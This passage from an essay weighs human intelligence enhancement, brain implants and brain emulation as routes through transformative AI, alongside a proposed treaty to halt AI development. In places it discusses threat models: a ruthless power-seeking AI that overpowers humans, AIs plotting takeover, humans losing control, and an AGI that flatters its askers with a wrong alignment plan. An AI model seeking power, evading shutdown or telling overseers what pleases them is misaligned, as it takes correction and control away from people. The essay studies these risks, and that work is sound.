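### The advocates' best reply

Most of these objections concern how much information an interface can carry. The newsletter Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that a new tool can change what people are able to think, and gave writing as an example. Before people could write down a thought and look at it, long chains of cause and effect must have been very hard to follow, and much of logic would have been out of reach. Writing made such thinking easier without making neurons any faster. The newsletter suggests that AI in close contact with the brain could have a similar effect,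 perhaps through headsets or earphones that need no surgery. It also argues that people have a great deal of know-how they cannot put into words, and that an AI with access to brain activity might be able to use it.

This is a good answer to niplav, whose argument assumes that a faster connection brings nothing qualitatively new. It also weakens the bonobo comparison, since literate people have the same kind of brain as their illiterate ancestors but can do things those ancestors could not. It doesn't answer Shulman's argument, though, because an AI can use writing too, and could use whatever replaced it. Humans could contribute unspoken know-how for a while, but once an AI had learned it from recordings, the AI would no longer need the people who supplied them. The newsletter concedes that nobody knows whether augmentation would let humans keep pace.

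Advocates can also use Musk's point about identity. If the AI is part of a person, its successes are that person's too, and it hardly matters which half did the work. People can see it that way, but feeling that they solved a problem is no evidence that their values guided the solution, and an AI that could write to the brain could produce that feeling anyway.

### What brain implants can do in late 2026

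Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024. The recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down. Electrodes in his motor cortex, which controls movement, pick up the movements he intends, and software turns them into movements of a cursor. He can use the device to play chess, but it doesn't help him choose his moves. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance that shares its title with Altman's post, overstates what the device does when it calls Arbaugh the closest thing there is to a cyborg and describes AI as fused into his brain.

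Neuralink had 12 implant recipients in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the total had passed 30 by November 2026. That month, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, the stage at which a company gathers the evidence it needs to sell a device. The trial aims to help people with paralysis control computers, and people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, may be eligible.

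Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy in selecting targets. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга* that one Neuralink participant reached 11.32 bits per second, roughly like picking the right square out of 1,000 a little more than once a second. The company had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and some users now needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of every day. Able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Neuralink figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The implant is a huge improvement for someone who cannot move her hands, but it would give a healthy person only slightly better cursor control than a mouse, and would require brain surgery.

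Speech implants have also improved. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that one participant with ALS in Neuralink's VOICE trial produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8 per cent of the words wrong. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, compares this with university trials. In 2023, a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with a 23.8 per cent error rate, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute. At the University of California, Davis, a participant with ALS has used an implant at home for 19 months and more than 3,800 hours, which is better evidence of a dependable device than a fast first week. All of these speeds are well below the 150 or so words a minute of ordinary conversation.

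Paradromics, a rival company, has far exceeded those rates in animals. In *Think Fast*, it reports more than 200 bits per second in sheep and puts transcribed human speech at about 40. If the result carries over to people, implants could one day send information out of the brain faster than talking does. Shulman would question whether a person has enough to say to make use of five times the speed of speech.

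Current devices connect to a tiny part of the brain. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, but only about 400 were giving signals in the second recipient in August 2024, according to Musk's estimate in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even if every electrode worked, there would be only one for every 84 million neurons. Precision Neuroscience, whose thin film of up to 1,024 electrodes rests on the brain's surface, thinks such counts are misleading. It has combined recordings from 70 patients into an atlas of the nervous system, and its co-founder Benjamin Rapoport says a whole-brain interface depends more on data than on hardware, as quoted in Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026). Better data should help software interpret a patient's intentions from few electrodes.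 But adding to the patient's working memory would also require sending information to the right places in the brain, and an atlas of recordings provides only part of what that requires.

Merge Labs and Forest Neurotech want to reach more of the brain with ultrasound. Forest's approach tracks changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more, so it may suit the study and treatment of mood better than a fast exchange of thoughts. Merge Labs also hopes to use molecules in place of electrodes, but has not yet shown that this works in people.

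None of these companies has reported that a device improved a healthy person's reasoning, and their trials in patients were not designed to test this. Neuralink's speech trial, for instance, mainly measures surgical and device-related harm over 12 months, with speech performance second. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore enhancement in healthy volunteers after it has shown consistent safety in patients.

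## How the vision compares with the other three and depends on them

Vision 3 cannot succeed on its own because enhanced people would live alongside whatever AIs everyone else builds. The table compares the four visions, with separate rows for the two stories about enhanced brains because they need very different things. The last column gives Byrnes's main worry about each, from *Four visions of Transformative AI success*.

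| Vision | Who makes the decisions | What researchers must solve | What someone must prevent | What worries Byrnes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Helper AIs | People, with AI help | How to make an AI do what its supervisor means | A ruthless autonomous AI | People with helpers could not fight one off |
| 2. Autonomous AIs | The AIs | How to give an AI good values of its own | Ruthless AIs outcompeting kind ones | The AIs have bad values and nobody can correct them |
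| 3. Enhanced brains, stepping stone | Enhanced people | How to raise intelligence a lot, and soon | Dangerous AI arriving first | They come too late or are only slightly abler |
| 3. Enhanced brains, end state | Enhanced or merged people | How to keep brains competitive with chips | Stronger AI on chips, permanently | Chips outclass any brain |
| 4. Don't build TAI | People as they are now | How to detect and stop forbidden AI work | All transformative AI, for a time or for ever | The ban fails, or ends with no better plan ready |

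In every vision, somebody has to stop dangerous AI. Byrnes worries less about this in Vision 2, because well-motivated autonomous AIs could invent technology, copy themselves and improve themselves without waiting for people. Enhanced people in the stepping-stone story lack these advantages, so they need someone else to keep the world safe while they grow up, study and work.

### Help from helper AIs

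Vision 1 could make Vision 3 happen sooner, because AI helpers could analyse genetic data, design editing tools and decode brain signals. According to *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI for narrow uses in biotechnology might speed up the work. But AI helpers can't make a child grow up faster, so implants and treatments for adults would gain more from their help than embryo selection would.

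Shulman expects little from enhancement before AGI and thinks an advanced AGI could quickly develop whole brain emulation. If he is right, enhanced people would matter mainly for the first few decisions, such as how to align the earliest AGI.

Byrnes's main reason for rejecting Vision 1 is that somebody will build a ruthless, power-seeking AI, by accident or on purpose, and people with helpers probably couldn't defend themselves against it. He is strongly pessimistic about this, though he says he is no expert and reasonable people disagree. Competition adds to the problem, because people who let their AIs make fast decisions for reasons nobody can follow will beat people who insist on checking, so humans could quickly lose all control. Byrnes thinks some optimists fool themselves by picturing closely supervised AIs when they think about safety, but AIs that work far too fast for anyone to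 supervise when they think about competition.

He also worries that Vladimir Putin would get a brilliant and loyal helper, though Putin's opponents would get one too. Another of his worries is that a society that runs on AI servants may be wrong, or may seem wrong to enough people that some of them build autonomous AIs instead.

The commenter who expected helpers to be highly autonomous argued that AI must do about 97 per cent of research tasks to speed up research 30-fold, because the tasks left to humans take as long as before. People might see only 1 per cent of what the AIs do, and the helpers could then work about as independently as the AIs of Vision 2. But the helpers' owners would still hold the weights on their own servers, monitor all inputs and outputs, retrain the AIs if they misbehave and switch them off if necessary.

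Byrnes answered that a helper's goals come from its supervisor, however freely it works. He also described a "murky" area between AIs that do ordinary work and AIs that plot to take over. This area includes decisions about politics, institutions and ethics, where people want things they might reject on reflection and where their conclusions depend on how somebody frames the choice. He doubts that an AI can learn to handle such decisions from the approval of ordinary people.

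Under Byrnes's distinction, an AI that spends months testing ways to edit stem cells is a helper, because its supervisor knows what success would look like. Whether anyone should build AGI at all is a murky question, and supporters of the stepping-stone story want enhanced people to answer it.

But the commenter's point weakens Byrnes's pessimism about defence. Another commenter suggested that a person would only need to approve the key steps of a large plan, so a helper would not be much slower than an unsupervised AI. That seems right for a plan to cure cancer, but less so for an attack that is over in minutes.

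### Emulated brains

Byrnes expects biological humans to lose their influence over the future within years of autonomous AIs reaching roughly human level. People could not earn a living, and would depend on the AIs' compassion much as infants, retirees and pets depend on working adults today. Enhanced people would be in the same position if the AIs were far enough ahead of them. The outcome would depend on the AIs' values, and it is hard even to say what those values should be, because the AIs would face situations that no human understands well enough to have an opinion about.

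Emulation is one answer, because it would keep a human mind but remove its biological limits. Engineers could copy the brains of unusually decent people, then speed up the copies and add virtual neurons.

Byrnes finds brain emulation attractive but thinks other AGI will probably come first. In 2023 he argued that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate a particular person also understands it well enough to build a brain-like AGI that doesn't copy anyone, which is easier. Emulation would have the best chance if scientists had complete wiring maps of human brains before they understood how brains learn. It might then arrive at almost the same time as other AGI, or a year or two earlier with secrecy and luck. Byrnes had a vague hope of whole human maps in the 2030s. Someone who works in the field replied that mapping even a whole mouse brain within a decade was somewhat optimistic.

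Byrnes still supports brain mapping. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, so it reveals little about the learning algorithm that AGI builders would need. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places the innate drives, would help explain where compassion comes from. If scientists understood the cortex before the hypothalamus and brainstem, their emulations might be as clever as the original people but lack the drives that made those people safe. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen also warns that a half-successful emulation project could itself be a major advance towards AGI.

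The 2026 assessment that supplied the earlier figures for the speed and cost of emulations is more pessimistic still. Without AGI, it puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Even with a superintelligence to help, technicians would have to grow neurons, test the method on mice, and slice and scan a human brain, which would take at least six months and more likely over a year. Each emulation would need roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. One per cent of the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulated people. On these figures, emulations could matter for the transition only if a worldwide moratorium held back stronger AI while engineers built the emulations.

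The figure of 20,000 data-centre chips is for simulating the brain neuron by neuron. Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI could run on a single gaming chip, because he expects engineers to understand the brain's algorithm and run that instead. If he is right, emulations might become cheap to run, but so would every other brain-like AGI. Whether or not he is right, emulation would probably arrive after other brain-like AGI.

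### How long a ban would have to last

The end-state story needs a lasting ban on stronger AI, while the stepping-stone story needs only a delay. Byrnes would be glad if transformative AI arrived in 17 years instead of 11, as long as people used the extra time to prepare something better. He also suspects that many popular proposals for delay would accidentally speed AI up.

Byrnes calls stopping for ever "crazy". Nobody can know today which AI policies will make sense in 50 years, and he would like a friendly superintelligence to exist eventually. He also thinks a permanent ban is infeasible. If human-level AI can run on one consumer graphics chip, governments would have to halt all progress on algorithms, including publications in neuroscience, or send police from house to house to confiscate the chips. One commenter objected that a ban need only last until industrial civilisation collapses,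 perhaps 200 to 300 years, but governments would still have to enforce it for all that time.

Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He guesses that one gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch as well as run it, and that the training would take 1,000 times less computation than companies used for language models in 2022. If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one. He expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until it is somewhere between zero and 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence. That research might take two years at most. An enhancement programme that began when the danger became obvious would therefore be about 20 years too late.

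His main evidence is the human brain. A small genome contains the instructions for building it, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to its basic design. This is good evidence that a compact and very capable learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that engineers will find an efficient version before a clumsy one. One critic argued that somebody with a huge cluster would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The critic estimated that moving from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one in the board game Go takes about 30 to 300 times more computation. If AGI develops like that, governments would have more warning and some large data centres to watch. A year's warning could help them stop a company, but it would be too short to raise and train a researcher.

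### MIRI's plan to halt AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the AI race before relying on enhancement. They say in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and could not win a race against companies that skip the problem. They hope enhancement would improve researchers' judgement as much as their speed. Alchemists believed they were learning to make gold, and today's alignment researchers may be just as unable to tell when an idea is wrong. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own rationalisations before they suffered the consequences.

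Producing such people would take the larger genetic changes that nobody can make yet. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the uncertainty and present enhancement as the most promising of several options. They want to raise intelligence slowly, in visibly altruistic people who work in a well-designed institution. They also think it reasonable to worry that such a group might seize power.

MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty for the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep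 more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and enforce the rules with inspections, export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures. The halt could last for decades, until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

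The treaty is weak against Byrnes's scenario. A training run using a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, about 2 × 10²² operations, would legally require approval. But he expects researchers to do the training on something like ten H100s, and a group with that few could avoid the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the agreement would not be robust to a successful new paradigm that needed far less computation. They add research restrictions partly for that reason.

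Ordinary progress creates a similar problem. By their figures, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need approval. An enhanced child would take about five times as long to grow up. For most of that childhood, counting chips would no longer be enough, and the halt would depend on stopping research.

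Byrnes considers restrictions on small-scale AI research so unlikely that he thinks discussing them is a waste of time. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before the courts threw the restriction out. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers trying to replace them, who can present their own work as the safer alternative. His objections are weaker if the models that companies are now scaling up become dangerous first. A treaty on large data centres would then cover the machines used to develop the dangerous models, and might delay dangerous AI long enough for at least the first enhanced children to grow up.

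### Whether abler people would still build AGI

Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement could help keep a halt in place. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he argues that people want AGI mainly for what it would bring, such as cures, cheap energy and longer lives. If millions of human geniuses were already supplying these things, people would have less reason to risk building AGI, and companies would find it harder to publicly justify building it. More capable researchers might also understand the danger sooner, and critics are much harder to dismiss when they are clearly smarter and better informed about AI than the people they criticize.

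This assumes that people would accept human genius as a substitute for AGI. But companies also want AGI because they could copy it, run it day and night and pay it nothing, and having more human geniuses would not change that. The enhanced people would also have to grow up first, so an abundance of genius might help prolong a halt to AGI development but could not help start one.

Benson-Tilsen gives the opposing case himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He distinguishes large, visible training projects from "Blue" research, theoretical work that people can do on ordinary computers. Blue research depends most on difficult new ideas, so it may gain the most from cleverer people. Regulation depends more on patient explanation and on giving politicians time to think, and extra intelligence speeds these up less. Alignment may also gain less than AGI research, because alignment researchers have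 few useful experiments to run and find it harder to divide the work among many people.

This should trouble anyone who shares Byrnes's picture of the future, because he expects Blue research to produce dangerous AGI. It may be the best reason to doubt that enhancement is a harmless stepping stone. One commenter noted that millions of people already have very high IQs and almost none of them work on the risk from AI, which suggests that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. The evidence is ambiguous, because most of those people have careers and families and no particular reason to become AI strategists. But it suggests that enhanced children would need more than a high IQ to be much use in this scenario.

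### Leaving the problem to future people

Some supporters of Visions 1 and 3 hope to leave the alignment problem to people who are better equipped to solve it. Byrnes's reservations about enhanced people also apply to people with AI helpers. Both groups may come late, have less time, and be only slightly more capable than today's researchers. He concludes that somebody must plan for Vision 2 now.

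If a halt succeeded, enhanced people would be much more likely to arrive in time and could have decades to work. Byrnes could then object only that enhancement might not make them much more capable. But nobody knows whether a halt will happen or last, and planning for autonomous AIs is most useful if it doesn't.

Another of Byrnes's objections to relying on AI assistance, from *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, is that an AGI asked for an alignment plan might simply try to please the people asking. Experts already disagree about alignment, so some of them must find wrong plans convincing. Byrnes also argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that by the time the new kind of AI could do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it. Enhanced humans have an advantage over AIs because, although they can fool themselves, they share everyone else's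 interest in a plan that works.

Byrnes's own research gives some support to the people he is arguing against. *My AGI safety research* describes two approaches to aligning a brain-like AGI, which are to give it particular desires directly, such as the desire to obey the law, or to give it something like human social instincts. He thinks both have severe, possibly unsolvable problems. If a capable researcher is still stuck after years of full-time work, the problem may well need someone more capable, though it may also need more people like him, since very few work on it.

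His argument is therefore a reason not to make Vision 3 the sole priority, but not a reason to reject it. Suppose, for illustration, that direct work has a 5 per cent chance of success and enhancement a 10 per cent chance. If the two were independent, doing both would give a 14.5 per cent chance, and stopping the direct work would lower it to 10 per cent. Direct work could also raise enhancement's chance of success, because enhanced researchers would have decades of results and failed attempts to build on. The two efforts compete for donors' money but much less for staff, since few people who can grow eggs from stem cells would otherwise work on designing an AGI's motives.
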